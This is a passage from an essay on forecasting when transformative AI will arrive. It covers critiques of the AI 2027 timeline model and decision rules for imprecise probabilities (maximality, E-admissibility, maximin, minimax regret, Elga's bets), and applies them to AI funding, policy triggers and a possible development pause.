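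The original simulation kept the 10% fixed, a value that Lifland told AXRP had simply seemed roughly reasonable. Changing it to 5% would double the 45 months to 90. But titotal's more basic objection was to the shape of the curve, since many other curves also rise faster than an exponential and there was little evidence for this one.

Lifland and Kokotajlo corrected several mistakes and paid titotal $500 for finding them. They agreed that their choice of curve was fairly arbitrary, but thought titotal's alternative less plausible. They mainly argued that AI will eventually outperform people at tasks of every length. Its time horizon will then be infinite, and a curve that doubles at a constant rate never reaches infinity. They also thought it better to estimate an important factor without data than to leave it out. In their view, even someone very confident that the curve wouldn't steepen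 by itself should put the chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 above 10%.

The argument about infinite horizons is a good reason to expect the curve to steepen at some point, but not at any particular date. Lifland's interviewer asked whether a curve that became infinite in 2045 might fit the data and another person's intuitions just as well. Lifland accepted that forecasts would keep depending on intuition until people agreed on a trend to extrapolate. The rebuilt model had the same weakness. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) points out that changing only the parameter for how sharply the curve steepens could move the forecast for the automated coder from 2028 to 2049.

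The original model had an even larger problem, unrelated to that curve. It assumed that if AI doubled the speed of research, software would keep improving twice as fast indefinitely, as though discoveries never got harder. Rebuilding the model moved its forecast for full automation of coding three to five years later, and the AI Futures Project says these changes affected its views more than new evidence did. It attributes about two years of the five-year shift to how the model treated AI's help with research, and another year to adding computing power for experiments. About three of the five years therefore came from the model's structure, and trying other values for the 10% would not have revealed the problem.

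The original model's median date for a superhuman coder was December 2028, but Lifland personally forecast 2030 to allow for unknown mistakes. That was closer to the rebuilt model's result, which was December 2031 with median settings. Lifland thinks titotal was right about some of the errors but too dismissive of this kind of modelling in general. Both positions are reasonable, but a model's results deserve little trust until other people have looked for its mistakes. Sarma and colleagues want independent institutions to routinely test influential takeoff models in this way.

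The AI Futures Project now estimates when the automated coder will arrive in three ways, using time horizons, AI companies' revenue, and how much AI speeds up programmers. For the programmer speed-up method, Kokotajlo estimated in 2026 that AI made programmers twice as fast, that the improvement above normal speed was doubling every 5 months, and that an automated coder would correspond to 20 times normal speed. The improvement would then have to grow from 1 to 19 times normal speed, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months.

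The AI Futures Project publishes the results of each method before combining them, which is good practice, and finds it encouraging that the three methods give similar dates. But this agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. All three methods feed into one larger model with the same assumptions about computing power and research, so an error in those assumptions would affect all of them.

### Matching the representation to the disagreement

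An interval or a probability box works when people accept the same equation and disagree only about the value of r. When they disagree about the equation, it is better to keep the models separate and give a range for r within each. Weights on the models are useful if there is evidence for them, such as experiments on how far extra labour can replace computing power.

Each model also needs its own account of how takeoff depends on the arrival date. Doublings shortened at least as quickly as in the original *AI 2027* model in 17% of the December 2025 simulations, and in about 35% of those in which a superhuman coder arrived in 2027. One reason is that if AI turns out to need less computing power and fewer discoveries than expected to automate coding, it will probably need less to go further. Kokotajlo wasn't sure about this link, and thought a late takeoff might be extremely fast because so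 many chips would have accumulated by then. A forecaster who used EARLY, MIDDLE and LATE would therefore do better to give each its own takeoff bounds.

Potential surprise is best suited to mechanisms that are missing from all of a forecaster's models. For example, the AI Futures Project's model doesn't include AI that designs and builds better chips. Mainly for this reason, Lifland put the chance of going from automated coder to superintelligence in under three years at 60%, rather than the model's 43%. In the 2026 update, another of the group's forecasters allowed for unknown delays by adding a 25% chance that takeoff to expert-level AI would last at least six months. These adjustments are sensible, but it would be hard to explain why 25% is a better figure than 10% or 40%.

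A forecaster could instead assign a surprise of 0.1 to automated chip production making takeoff faster than in any of the models, 0.2 to a data shortage making it slower than in any of them, and 0.4 to an undiscovered error having the same effect. Under Shackle's rules, the surprise at a takeoff outside the models' range is the smallest of these, 0.1, so the forecaster's belief that takeoff will stay within the range is also only 0.1. A planner can't use this to calculate an expected value, but such a low belief is a reason not to treat the fastest and slowest models as the limits of what could happen.

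## Choosing an action without a single probability

A funder who can't settle on one forecast still has to decide how to spend the budget. With a single probability distribution, the usual advice is to choose the option with the highest expected value. A credal set gives each option a range of expected values instead, so the funder needs another rule for comparing them. Philosophers and statisticians have proposed several, and the choice of rule can change which action the funder takes, even when the forecasts are the same.

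Suppose the funder has three options. An emergency program would prepare for transformative AI within a few years and neglect everything else. Steady capacity-building would train people and set up institutions that become most useful in the 2030s. Waiting would save the money until the situation is clearer. The payoffs below are invented, in arbitrary units of value:

| | EARLY | MIDDLE | LATE |
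|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency program | 60 | 10 | −20 |
| Steady capacity-building | 20 | 40 | 10 |
| Waiting | −40 | 10 | 20 |

Multiplying these payoffs by each forecaster's probabilities gives the expected values:

| | Forecaster one | Forecaster two | Forecaster three | Equal-weight average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency program | 29 | 6.5 | −8.5 | 9 |
| Steady capacity-building | 24 | 22.5 | 18 | 21.5 |
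| Waiting | −13 | 4.5 | 14.5 | 2 |

### Rules for a credal set

A funder who averages the three forecasts will choose capacity-building, which has an expected value of 21.5. The other rules keep the forecasts separate.

Maximality excludes an option only if some one alternative has a higher expected value under every distribution in the set. In symbols, it excludes f if there is an option g such that

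E_p(g) > E_p(f) for every p in C.

Building beats waiting by 37, 18 and 3.5 under the three forecasts, so maximality excludes waiting. It permits both the program and building, because the program does better than building under the first forecast but worse under the other two. Adding every weighted average of the forecasts to the set would not change this result.

E-admissibility, which Levi defends, permits an option only if it has the highest expected value under at least one distribution in the set. The program is best under forecaster one's distribution and building is best under the other two, so E-admissibility also permits both and excludes waiting. *Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities* (Troffaes, 2007) states that the two rules always agree when there are only two options, but they can disagree when there are more.

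Maximin expected value ranks each option by its lowest expected value in the set. These are −8.5 for the program, 18 for building and −13 for waiting, so the funder should build.

Minimax regret selects the option whose largest shortfall from the best option is smallest. If forecaster one is right, building is worth 5 less than the program. If forecaster three is right, the program is worth 26.5 less than building. These are the largest shortfalls for building and the program, and the largest for waiting is 42, so building is also the choice under this rule. An older version of the rule, which Denœux (2018) describes in *Decision-Making with Belief Functions* for people who know nothing about the probabilities, measures regret for each outcome instead of each forecaster. The largest shortfall is then 40 for both the program (if the outcome is LATE) and building (if it is EARLY), so they tie.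 Anyone who reports a minimax-regret result should therefore say which version they used.

So far the funder could choose building under any of these rules. Now suppose the program would be worth 120 in EARLY instead of 60, perhaps because it would prevent a much worse accident. Its expected values rise to 59, 18.5 and −5.5, with an average of 24, and the rules no longer agree:

| Rule | Program worth 60 in EARLY | Program worth 120 in EARLY |
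|---|---|---|
| Expected value, equal-weight average | Building | Program |
| Maximality | Program or building | Program or building |
| E-admissibility | Program or building | Program or building |
| Maximin expected value | Building | Building |
| Minimax regret, by forecaster | Building | Program |

As the program's EARLY payoff rises, minimax regret switches to the program at about 99, the average at 110, and maximin at 590. Maximin switches so late because the program's lowest expected value comes from forecaster three, who gives EARLY a probability of only 0.05. Maximin therefore gives the most sceptical forecaster almost complete control over whether to run the program, which is a serious drawback if that forecaster is in the set only because nobody could find a mistake in their argument.

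A different weakness of minimax regret is that adding an option nobody would choose can change the recommendation. Suppose someone offers the funder a large bet against early arrival, worth −100 in EARLY, 0 in MIDDLE and 60 in LATE. The bet has a regret of 97 if forecaster one is right. But forecaster three values it at 37, which raises the program's largest regret from 23.5 to 42.5, while building's stays at 35. Under minimax regret, the funder should now turn down the bet but switch from the program to building, even though neither has changed.

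Troffaes compares most of these rules on a choice among six bets on a coin whose probability of heads is between 0.28 and 0.70. Maximin picks one bet, E-admissibility permits three and maximality permits four. E-admissibility excludes the bet that maximin picks, so a very cautious person may want an option that isn't best under any distribution in the set.

### The same choice with belief functions and surprise

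The combined belief function from capability trends and slow adoption puts some of its mass on groups of outcomes, such as "EARLY or MIDDLE". To find an option's lowest expected value, the funder assumes the worst outcome within each group:

lower E(f) = Σ m(A) × (the smallest payoff of f in A).

To find the highest expected value of each option, the funder uses the largest payoff in each group. Expected value ranges from 8 to 39 for the program, from 21 to 36 for building and from −19 to 5 for waiting. The funder can rule out waiting because its highest expected value is below the lowest for either of the other options. A pessimist who compares the lowest values will choose building, and an optimist who compares the highest will choose the program.

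Denœux also describes a compromise, the Hurwicz criterion, which gives the low end a weight of α and the high end a weight of 1 − α. Under this criterion, the funder should choose the program only if α is below about 0.19, which is very optimistic. A critic could say that α is as arbitrary as a single probability. However, α describes the funder's attitude to ambiguity rather than anything about AI, so the funder is at least the right person to choose it.

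Smets would have the funder convert the masses into pignistic probabilities, which are 0.35 for EARLY, 0.50 for MIDDLE and 0.15 for LATE. The expected values are then 23 for the program, 29 for building and −6 for waiting. But dividing the future more finely changes these probabilities and can change the decision. If the program were worth 77 in EARLY, it would beat building by 29.2 to 28.5. If the funder then split LATE into "2041 to 2060" and "after 2060 or never", with the same payoffs in both, building would win by 27.1 to 26.5. Smets's answer was to choose a list of outcomes for betting before calculating anything. Denœux replies that it isn't always clear how to choose the list, and that people often overlook this step.

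The forecaster who used potential surprise found EARLY and MIDDLE wholly unsurprising and gave LATE a surprise of 0.3. Under Shackle's method, the funder compares the most striking gain and the most striking loss from each option. With the program, the funder could gain 60 without surprise or lose 20 with mild surprise. Building could bring a gain of 40 without surprise and can't bring a loss. Waiting looks clearly worst, because it could bring a loss of 40 without surprise and a gain of at most 20. The choice between the other two depends on whether the program's extra 20 of possible gain makes up for a mildly surprising loss of 20, and Shackle leaves that judgment to the funder.

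The method also needs a meaningful zero. Adding 25 to every payoff in the table would leave the differences in expected value unchanged, but it would remove the program's possible loss. The funder therefore has to decide what counts as breaking even, which comparing expected values doesn't require.

If the funder instead uses the surprise values as bounds on probability, LATE can have any probability up to 0.7 and the other outcomes can have any probability. Building is then worth between 13 and 40, and waiting between −40 and 17. Maximality excludes waiting, because building is worth at least 2 more under every distribution within the bounds. A funder who compared only the two ranges could not exclude waiting, because the ranges overlap and the comparison ignores that both values depend on the same probabilities.

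### Elga's two bets

Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, gives the best-known argument against imprecise credences, which concerns how people who have them make a series of decisions. He argues that no decision rule for imprecise credences is acceptable, and concludes that a perfectly rational person always has precise credences.

The argument needs only two bets. In the running example, an AI system's success on a research project moved the interval for EARLY to [0.14, 0.71]. Suppose someone then offers you these bets, one immediately after the other:

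- Bet A loses $10 if the outcome is EARLY and wins $15 if it isn't.
- Bet B wins $15 if the outcome is EARLY and loses $10 if it isn't.

You know in advance that both offers are coming, and you will learn nothing about AI between them. If you accept both, you win $15 on one and lose $10 on the other, for a guaranteed profit of $5.

If your probability for EARLY is p, bet A has an expected value of 15 − 25p and bet B has one of 25p − 10. You will want A if p is below 0.6 and B if p is above 0.4. Every value of p meets at least one of these conditions, so nobody with a precise probability turns down both bets.

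With the interval, the expected value of A runs from −$2.75 to $11.50 and that of B from −$6.50 to $7.75. Maximality permits you to refuse either bet. Maximin requires you to refuse each one if it is offered alone, because its lowest expected value is negative. If you refuse both, you get nothing, when accepting both would have guaranteed you $5. Elga thinks refusing both is plainly irrational.

These particular bets cause trouble only because the interval extends below 0.4 and above 0.6. Before the research project, when the interval for EARLY was [0.05, 0.50], all three forecasters would have accepted bet A. But Elga points out that for any imprecise probability, there is a pair of bets that causes the same trouble, so narrowing the interval doesn't solve the problem.

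One reply is to plan ahead. Suppose you follow maximin and think about B before deciding on A. If you refuse A, you will also refuse B and get nothing. If you accept A, you will also accept B, because taking both bets guarantees $5, while refusing B could leave you with an expected loss. So you should accept A. Chandler proves in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp* that maximin never leads you to refuse both bets if you expect to remember your first choice, keep the same beliefs and go on choosing rationally. Under the same conditions, E-admissibility and maximality still allow you to refuse both.

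Elga (2012), in *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp*, accepts that maximin escapes his original criticism, but notes that it sometimes requires people to pay to avoid relevant information. In the earlier example of dilation, the $40 ticket on heads has an expected profit of $10 before the informant speaks. Afterwards, a maximin buyer refuses the ticket if "heads" and "EARLY" agree, and takes it if they disagree. Under forecaster one's distribution, a buyer who listens first has an even chance of taking a ticket with an expected profit of $10, so the expected profit from listening is $5. No other distribution in the set gives a lower figure, so a maximin buyer who foresees these choices should pay nearly $5 not to hear the report.

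Sud (2013), in *A forward looking decision rule for imprecise credences*, proposes a more permissive rule that is also forward-looking. It considers every series of choices that is best under some distribution in the set, which here means accepting A only, B only or both. If you accept A, you will complete one of these series whatever you do about B, but if you refuse A, you could end up refusing both. The rule therefore requires you to accept A and then lets you accept or refuse B.

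Sud's rule has an odd consequence when a different person makes the second decision. If you decide whether to take bet A and your twin then decides whether to take bet B, but all the winnings and losses are yours, the rule now allows you to refuse A, even though the money at stake is the same. Sud also concludes that the rule works for a limited range of cases, and that a more elaborate series of bets can repair Elga's argument.

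Other replies restrict which series of choices are permissible. For example, when you refuse A, you might form a plan that commits you to accepting B, or refusing both might be irrational even though each refusal is permissible by itself. Elga objects to both replies with the example of Sally, who cares only about money. In one case she has already refused A, and in the other she was never offered it. When she considers B, her beliefs and the amounts she could win or lose are the same in both cases, so Elga sees no reason why refusing B would be irrational only in the first.

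This objection is strong against a rule for Sally but weaker against a rule for a funder, who has to answer for a whole portfolio and has good reason to keep track of earlier decisions. The funder can also avoid the problem by considering both bets together when possible. Accepting both is worth $5 more than refusing both under every distribution, so maximality excludes refusing both when a single choice includes both options. Chandler notes that nobody in Elga's example gets to make that single choice.

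Elga considers two more ways out. One is for your credences to narrow when you act, so that refusing A moves the interval for EARLY to [0.60, 0.71] and makes B attractive. But then someone unsure about the weather could become confident of rain by putting on a raincoat, which makes no sense. The other is to bet according to the midpoint of the interval, which would mean valuing a $100 ticket on EARLY at exactly $42.50. Elga asks why anyone who objects to precise probabilities should accept precise prices. Elga later acknowledged a worse problem, which is that the midpoint rule can lead to bets that no rational person with precise probabilities would make. With the original three forecasts, for example, the midpoints for EARLY, MIDDLE and LATE are 0.275, 0.30 and 0.45. They add up to 1.025, so someone using the rule would pay up to $102.50 for three $100 tickets of which only one can pay out.

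Some philosophers accept that it can be rational to refuse both bets. Elga acknowledges that Levi is one of them. *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?* (Bradley and Steele 2014) argues that people with imprecise credences can make reasonable sequences of decisions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Bradley and Steele defend rules that permit refusing both bets, and adds that the same difficulty arises for anyone who finds two goods impossible to compare, whatever they think about probability. If Elga's argument were sound, it would apparently also show that no goods are incomparable, which seems too strong a conclusion to draw from two bets.

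### Small improvements

As with the ticket on EARLY, a small improvement to one option does not always settle an undecided funder's choice. Suppose a supplier cuts its prices, making the original version of the emergency program worth 2 more in every outcome. The program's expected values rise to 31, 8.5 and −6.5. Forecaster one still prefers the program and the other two still prefer building, so maximality permits both, as before.

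Only a much larger change would make one option better under all three forecasts. The program would have to improve by more than 26.5 in every outcome to beat building, or get worse by more than 5 for building to beat it. With the equal-weight average, the two options tie when the program improves by 12.5, and any further improvement makes the program the better choice.

This insensitivity is reasonable as a description of someone who can't compare the options. A price cut is not evidence about when transformative AI will arrive, so it would be strange if a small one resolved a disagreement about that. But the insensitivity can lead to bad trades. Maximality permits a funder who already has the improved program to exchange it for building, and later to exchange building for the original program. As with Elga's bets, each decision is permissible by itself, but together they leave the funder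 worse off by 2 in every outcome. A funder can avoid the loss only by taking earlier decisions into account.

### Does maximality permit too much?

Levi and others object that maximality permits options that are best under no distribution. Suppose the funder could split the budget equally between the program and building, but would waste a little by running both. The split might be worth 39 in EARLY, 24 in MIDDLE and −6 in LATE, each 1 less than the average of the program's and building's payoffs in that outcome. Its expected values are 25.5, 13.5 and 3.75 under the three forecasts.

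The compromise beats building if forecaster one is right and beats the program if forecaster two or three is right. Maximality permits the compromise because no single alternative is better under every forecast. But E-admissibility excludes it because it never has the highest expected value, even if the set includes every weighted average of the forecasts.

A good argument for excluding the compromise is that the funder could instead toss a fair coin, running the program on heads and building on tails. The expected payoff would be 40, 25 or −5 depending on the outcome, always 1 more than the compromise. Troffaes makes the same point about one of the six coin bets, and notes that maximality and E-admissibility agree once people can randomize between options in this way. However, Levi (1999), in *Imprecise and Indeterminate Probabilities*, thinks real decisions rarely allow every such mixture.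 A public body, for example, would find it hard to defend deciding a large part of its budget by tossing a coin.

Levi argues against maximality with a pair of bets, without relying on coin tosses. Suppose you know nothing about which of two things will happen, and you can bet on either one or decline. Each bet wins $55 or loses $45. Whatever the probabilities, at least one bet has a positive expected value, so declining is never best. If each bet instead wins $45 or loses $55, declining is best when the chances are close to even. E-admissibility therefore rules out declining in the first case but not in the second, while maximality permits all three choices in both. Levi thinks a rule should distinguish the two cases.

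E-admissibility can exclude the option a cautious person would want. *Extensions of Expected Utility Theory and Some Limitations of Pairwise Comparisons* (Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues) gives an example with two opposite bets that pay 1 or nothing, each with a probability of winning between 0.25 and 0.75, and a safe option worth 0.4. Maximin picks the safe option, E-admissibility permits only the two bets, and maximality permits all three. E-admissibility also permits the safe option against either bet alone, but forbids it when both bets are available. Someone who wants protection against having picked the wrong distribution may find that hard to accept.

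Maximality becomes more permissive as the set of forecasts grows. Suppose a fourth forecaster joins the panel and gives EARLY a probability of 0.01, MIDDLE 0.09 and LATE 0.90. Under this forecast, the original program is worth −16.5, building 12.8 and waiting 18.5. Waiting is now best under one forecast in the set, so maximality permits all three original options and doesn't help the funder choose. The equal-weight average, maximin and minimax regret by forecaster all still select building.

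Defenders can reply that the rule only reflects how little the evidence settles. Troffaes sees it as an advantage of maximality and E-admissibility that they permit fewer options as beliefs become more precise. Maximin usually picks a single option even when people know nothing about the probabilities, which may give the false impression that the evidence supports the choice.

Still, the funder can't spend the same money on two permissible options. *Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities* (2026) notes that maximality and E-admissibility need a further convention for choosing one, and recommends fixing the decision rule before seeing any results. In the version of the table where the program is worth 120 in EARLY, a funder who used maximality and then broke the tie by minimax regret would choose the program, while one who broke it by maximin would choose building. A funder who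 hadn't committed to a tie-breaker in advance could pick whichever one favoured the option they already preferred.

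## What the choice of representation changes in AI policy and funding

Governments and funders don't have a table of payoffs for their decisions about AI. They can still ask whether an imprecise forecast would change what they decide or only how they reach the decision.

### What one broad distribution already supports

Ord's advice in the Forethought essay needs only a single probability distribution. It starts with two mistakes that Ord thinks are common in policy. One is to treat uncertainty as permission to believe any credible date, like a mayor who hears that the local volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't. The other is to wait for the uncertainty to resolve, which probably won't happen until transformative AI is almost here.

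Ord recommends hedging by putting somewhat more effort into preparing for early arrival than its probability alone would justify, because the world will be least prepared then. Suppose a funder divides a budget among three projects, one for each outcome, and each doubling of spending on a given project adds the same value. The best share for each project is then proportional to the probability of its outcome multiplied by how much work on that outcome matters. The equal-weight average of the three forecasts puts the probability of EARLY at 25%. If work on EARLY matters twice as much as work on either other outcome, its best share is 40% of the budget.

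With the forecasts kept separate, the best share for EARLY is 67% according to forecaster one, 33% according to forecaster two and 10% according to forecaster three. All three would fund every project, so imprecision doesn't affect the decision to hedge, but it leaves the size of the hedge undetermined. Ord is also unsure about the size. He thinks governments, academics and civil society do too little to prepare for early arrival, while people already working on AI safety may have gone beyond hedging to betting on it.

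Ord thinks those specialists probably undervalue work that takes five years or more to pay off, such as founding a research field, training students or writing a book. The chance that the book comes out too late reduces its expected value by only a fifth. But he also says that quick work has extra value because AI safety is more neglected now than it will be later. He guesses that someone whose best option takes five to ten years to pay off should stick with it about half the time.

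In the earlier example, the book beat a project worth 40% as much, whichever forecaster was right. But if that project is quick work on AI safety, and neglect of the field raises its value by half, the 40% becomes 60%. Forecaster one would then choose the project, and the other two would still choose the book. Imprecision affects the choice here only because the options are now close in value.

Google DeepMind relies on an even looser forecast in its 2025 paper on AGI safety. It treats timelines as highly uncertain, considers it plausible that powerful AI will arrive by 2030, and calls for safety measures that developers could deploy at short notice. It therefore concentrates on measures that fit easily into its current training methods.

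Knowing that EARLY is "plausible" can be enough for this kind of decision. If being ready costs c and would prevent a loss of L in the EARLY outcome, it is worth paying for when the probability of EARLY is above c/L. All three forecasters would pay if L is more than 20 times c, and none would if L is less than twice c. For cheap precautions against a catastrophe, L could easily be more than 20 times c, in which case the forecasters can agree to pay without settling the probability.

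### Testing plans against many futures

Robust decision making is a method for finding plans that work acceptably in a wide range of futures. Lempert, Popper and colleagues (2013), in *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions*, describe it as running the usual analysis backward. Analysts start with a plan and look for the futures in which it fails, instead of predicting the future and then choosing a plan to suit. The process has four steps:

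1. The people making the decision agree on their goals, the available strategies and what they are unsure about.
2. A computer model calculates how each strategy performs under hundreds or thousands of combinations of assumptions.
3. Analysts search the results for the conditions that separate a strategy's failures from its successes.
4. The decision-makers weigh the trade-offs and revise the strategies, for example by adding a trigger for changing course, and then test them again.

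A water agency in Southern California used the method on a plan it had made in 2005 without considering climate change. Analysts tested the plan in 200 cases, and in about 120 of them the total cost was at least 20% above the original estimate. Three of the six uncertain factors caused these overruns, but only in combination: a drop of at least 10% in rainfall, less rain soaking into the ground, and unexpectedly large climate effects on imported water.

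The agency could keep the same plan but compare supply with demand every five years and act if the gap grew too large. This reduced the expensive cases from about 120 to about 30. The agency eventually chose a version with more recycling and water storage for dry years. That version failed in 25 cases.

In a second example, the method reversed an official finding. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the US government guaranteed insurers against very large losses from terrorism, and in 2007 Congress had to decide whether to continue this. The Congressional Budget Office and the Treasury estimated that continuing the guarantee would cost taxpayers money, but they assumed that Congress would otherwise pay nothing to uninsured property owners after an attack. Lempert and colleagues let this compensation vary from 0 to 100%, along with 16 other uncertain quantities. They found that at almost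 any level of compensation above zero, continuing the guarantee would have saved taxpayers money.

That useful correction didn't depend on imprecise probabilities, since a single broad distribution for what Congress would pay would probably have reversed the finding too. *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026), a climate study, is a better example of imprecision changing the result. It averages over the uncertain numbers within each model of the climate and the economy, but keeps the models separate and looks for the policy with the smallest maximum regret across them. This approach favours faster emissions cuts.

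Adding a trigger can also help the funder who was choosing between an emergency program, steady capacity-building and waiting. Suppose the funder starts by building capacity, watches for signs of early arrival, and switches to the program if they appear. Switching late might yield 45 in EARLY, compared with the program's 60, and watching might reduce the value of building by 1 in each of the other outcomes. The adaptive plan would then be worth 45, 39 and 9. Its expected values under the three forecasts are 36, 26.7 and 18.3, each higher than any original option's under the same forecast. Maximality permitted both the program and building before, but now permits only the adaptive plan.

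However, this assumes that the signs are reliable. If one in ten LATE futures produced a false alarm, and the funder then lost 20 on the program, the plan's expected value under forecaster three would fall to about 16.3. Building is worth 18 under that forecast, so the funder would again have two permissible options.

### Planning for AI without agreeing on a date

Sarma and colleagues recommend a similar approach in their review of AGI forecasting for RAND, which also published the work on water and insurance. They point out that military planners don't wait to agree on the probability of a war over Taiwan before preparing for one. Governments could likewise use AGI forecasts to find scenarios that are plausible, serious and hard to handle. Forecasts would also be more useful if they were conditional, because an official who knows that an event has a 20% chance still doesn't know whether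 a particular policy would change that chance.

People often argue for assuming short timelines because preparing too late would be far worse than preparing too early. If transformative AI arrives in the early 2030s and nobody is ready, companies might deploy dangerous systems without safeguards. If it arrives in 2050, a government that prepared in the 2020s will have paid early for experts and testing facilities that are useful anyway.

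The costs of preparing too early are harder to see. Badly designed rules can favour large companies over start-ups, discourage open-source development and hold back defensive uses of AI, and nobody can count the inventions that people never pursued. Sarma and colleagues also warn that the argument can justify almost any amount of spending. This follows from the formula for readiness, because a large enough loss makes c/L smaller than any probability a forecaster is likely to give. Their answer is to look first for policies that are worthwhile on any timeline, and to say openly which policies are not:

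| Policy | What should determine the timing |
|---|---|
| Technical experts in government, testing of AI systems, tracking of progress, international forums | Begin now, on any timeline |
| Research funding, computing infrastructure, training | Continue steadily, on any timeline |
| Security and safety measures | Demonstrated capabilities, assuming the shorter plausible timelines |
| Support for displaced workers | Observed effects on jobs and pay, with the systems built in advance |
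| Aggressive near-term safety requirements | Makes sense only if timelines are short |
| Waiting to see how jobs change | Makes sense only if timelines are longer |

For the first two rows, a government could use any of the three forecasts and reach the same decision. For the last two, forecasters one and three would give opposite advice, and averaging their forecasts would hide the disagreement. Even the decision in the first row could fail if AGI arrives soon. Some heads of AI companies expect it within one to four years, and Sarma and colleagues accept that many of the preparations they recommend might not be ready by then.

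Sarma and colleagues are also cautious about tripwires, thresholds that would automatically set off a policy. AI systems have already passed professional exams and reached top scores on tests that were meant to stay hard for years, and no single achievement changed policy dramatically. People struggle to choose a threshold in advance, and they argue about its significance once AI crosses it. Sarma and colleagues prefer triggers for reconsidering a plan. If AI could complete software projects lasting several weeks by itself, for example, or had automated more than half of AI research, planners would have to revise the assumptions behind longer timelines.

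In *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, Mengesha (2026) proposes that AI companies, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies each file plans with a public registry, stating what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they would commit. Regulators could then find gaps before a crisis. Mengesha recognises that badly set triggers can cause false alarms, which damage credibility, or miss warnings, which lets harm build up. *Tactical and operational exploratory modeling for AI* points out that if companies and governments hide their progress, a warning sign may become visible only when it is already time to act.

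That essay proposes building an open-source model to test AI policies against tens of thousands of futures. Its author knew of nobody doing this for AI governance. Mengesha's paper also recommends robust decision making but includes no simulations. There are therefore no failure counts for AI policies to compare with the water agency's 120 out of 200.

The European think tank CFG did something similar with expert judgment in *AI Preparedness*. It started with more than forty policy options and five futures: AI progress levels off, a few companies dominate, the United States and China race, governments cooperate, or AI automates its own development. Evaluators rated each option's urgency, political feasibility, difficulty and performance across the futures, then voted for their top ten. CFG kept twenty options, including hiring AI experts into government at close to industry pay. It flagged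 an option as potentially controversial if at least three evaluators saw serious risks in particular futures.

This is a sensible way to draw up a shortlist, but a weak test of whether a plan is robust. CFG rates its proposed international AI laboratory, modelled on the physics laboratory CERN, from "critical" to "still valuable" across the five futures, so it fails in none of them. The ratings also don't show what else the same money could have bought. CFG warns governments not to pick individual options from the list, because some depend on others. The laboratory, for example, needs computing power from another of the twenty proposals. An option that looks good in all five futures when judged separately may still be a poor choice for a government that can afford only half the list.

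### When an action could help or harm

People disagree about whether a pause in AI development would help at all, whereas the uncertainty discussed so far has been about when preparations will be needed and how much they will help. A pause would give safety researchers and lawmakers more time. But reckless developers might ignore it, and responsible ones might keep building systems privately and release them all at once when the pause ended.

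Suppose someone's credence that a pause would lower the risk of catastrophe is [0.45, 0.65], and that a helpful pause would do as much good as a harmful one would do damage. If we call that amount 1, the expected value of a pause ranges from −0.10 to 0.30. Someone who used the midpoint, 0.55, would get 0.10 and support the pause, whereas maximality permits either choice, so imprecision changes the verdict here.

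The result depends on the stakes as well as on the interval. If the harm from a harmful pause would be less than about 80% of the benefit from a helpful one, a pause has a positive expected value throughout the interval. Fairly modest evidence could also settle the question. An observation 1.25 times as likely if a pause helps as if it harms would raise a probability of 0.45 to just above 0.5. But researchers tend to study narrower questions, such as how many companies would comply, and people may still disagree about what the findings imply for the pause as a whole.

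*From Cluelessness to Clarity* recounts how the researcher Anthony DiGiovanni uses the pause to argue that we may have no justified reason to prefer either option. *3. Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness* (DiGiovanni, 2025) extends the argument to people who want to do the most good for everyone, including those in the distant future. Such people can't imagine many of the futures that matter, and DiGiovanni doubts that their intuitions account for these futures precisely enough to compare strategies.

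The same problem arises outside AI. *Maximal Cluelessness* (Mogensen, 2021) considers a choice between giving to the Against Malaria Foundation, which provides bed nets, and the Make-A-Wish Foundation, which grants wishes to critically ill children. Bed nets save lives, which favors the Against Malaria Foundation. But saving lives may also increase the population, which could affect natural resources, innovation and economic growth for centuries, for better or worse. These indirect effects could far outweigh the direct ones. If a credal set includes some distributions on which Make-A-Wish does more good overall, maximality permits giving to either charity.

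Unknown long-run effects cancel out in cases of what the philosopher Hilary Greaves calls simple cluelessness. For example, saving a stranger's life might cause a genocide thousands of years later, but it might equally prevent one. *The Cluelessness Objection* contrasts this with complex cluelessness, where there are systematic reasons on both sides and no clear way to weigh them. Population growth and a pause in AI development are both cases of complex cluelessness, so we can't assume that their unknown effects cancel out.

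Mogensen concludes that if we take the long-run future seriously and admit how uncertain it is, we have no compelling decision theory that supports the usual priorities of effective altruists, who try to use evidence to do as much good as possible. Some philosophers think this counts against imprecise credences or maximality, because it seems absurd that giving to either charity is permissible. Defenders can answer that maximality still has sensible implications for ordinary aims. For example, it rules out wandering blindly into traffic if the aim is to avoid injury. On this view, the trouble comes from trying to evaluate every consequence for all time.

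*Bracketing Cluelessness* (Clifton, 2025) develops a rule along these lines, in which people set aside the consequences they are clueless about and decide on the rest. In the charity example, the decision could then rest on the children whom bed nets save. The rule can give conflicting answers when there are several equally good ways to choose what to set aside. It also looks less helpful for deciding on a pause, because the effect on catastrophic risk is the main reason to consider one. Setting that effect aside might leave only the delay to useful products, which would be a strange basis for the decision.

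*From Cluelessness to Clarity* suggests comparing the worst cases instead. This doesn't settle the matter either, because dangerous systems could reach the public with or without a pause. More promisingly, the essay then considers how far people could improve each worst case. If development continues, companies could test systems more thoroughly and release them in stages. If it pauses, governments could use the time to agree on rules for restarting. A pause that ended gradually might avoid the sudden release of stored-up systems. It could be better than the original pause under every probability distribution in the set, even if nobody could say whether it was better than no pause.

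Critics can also reject the standard of justification. *Announcing*, the call for entries in a competition for critiques of DiGiovanni's argument, lists the premise that preferring an option is justified only if it has higher expected value, broadly understood, and not merely a rule of thumb in its favour. A government might reject this premise and choose between permissible options on other grounds, such as its duties to people alive today or what voters will accept. Those are reasonable ways to decide, but they provide no evidence that a pause would reduce the risk.

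### Who chooses the futures?

A common objection to robust planning is that it still uses probabilities implicitly. Someone has to decide which futures are plausible enough to test, and leaving one out has the same effect as giving it a probability of zero. Running the model more times doesn't help, because no number of runs can reveal a danger that the model leaves out. Dominitz and Manski (2025), in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, note that standard decision theory has a similar limit, because the decision-maker must list the possible states of the world in advance.

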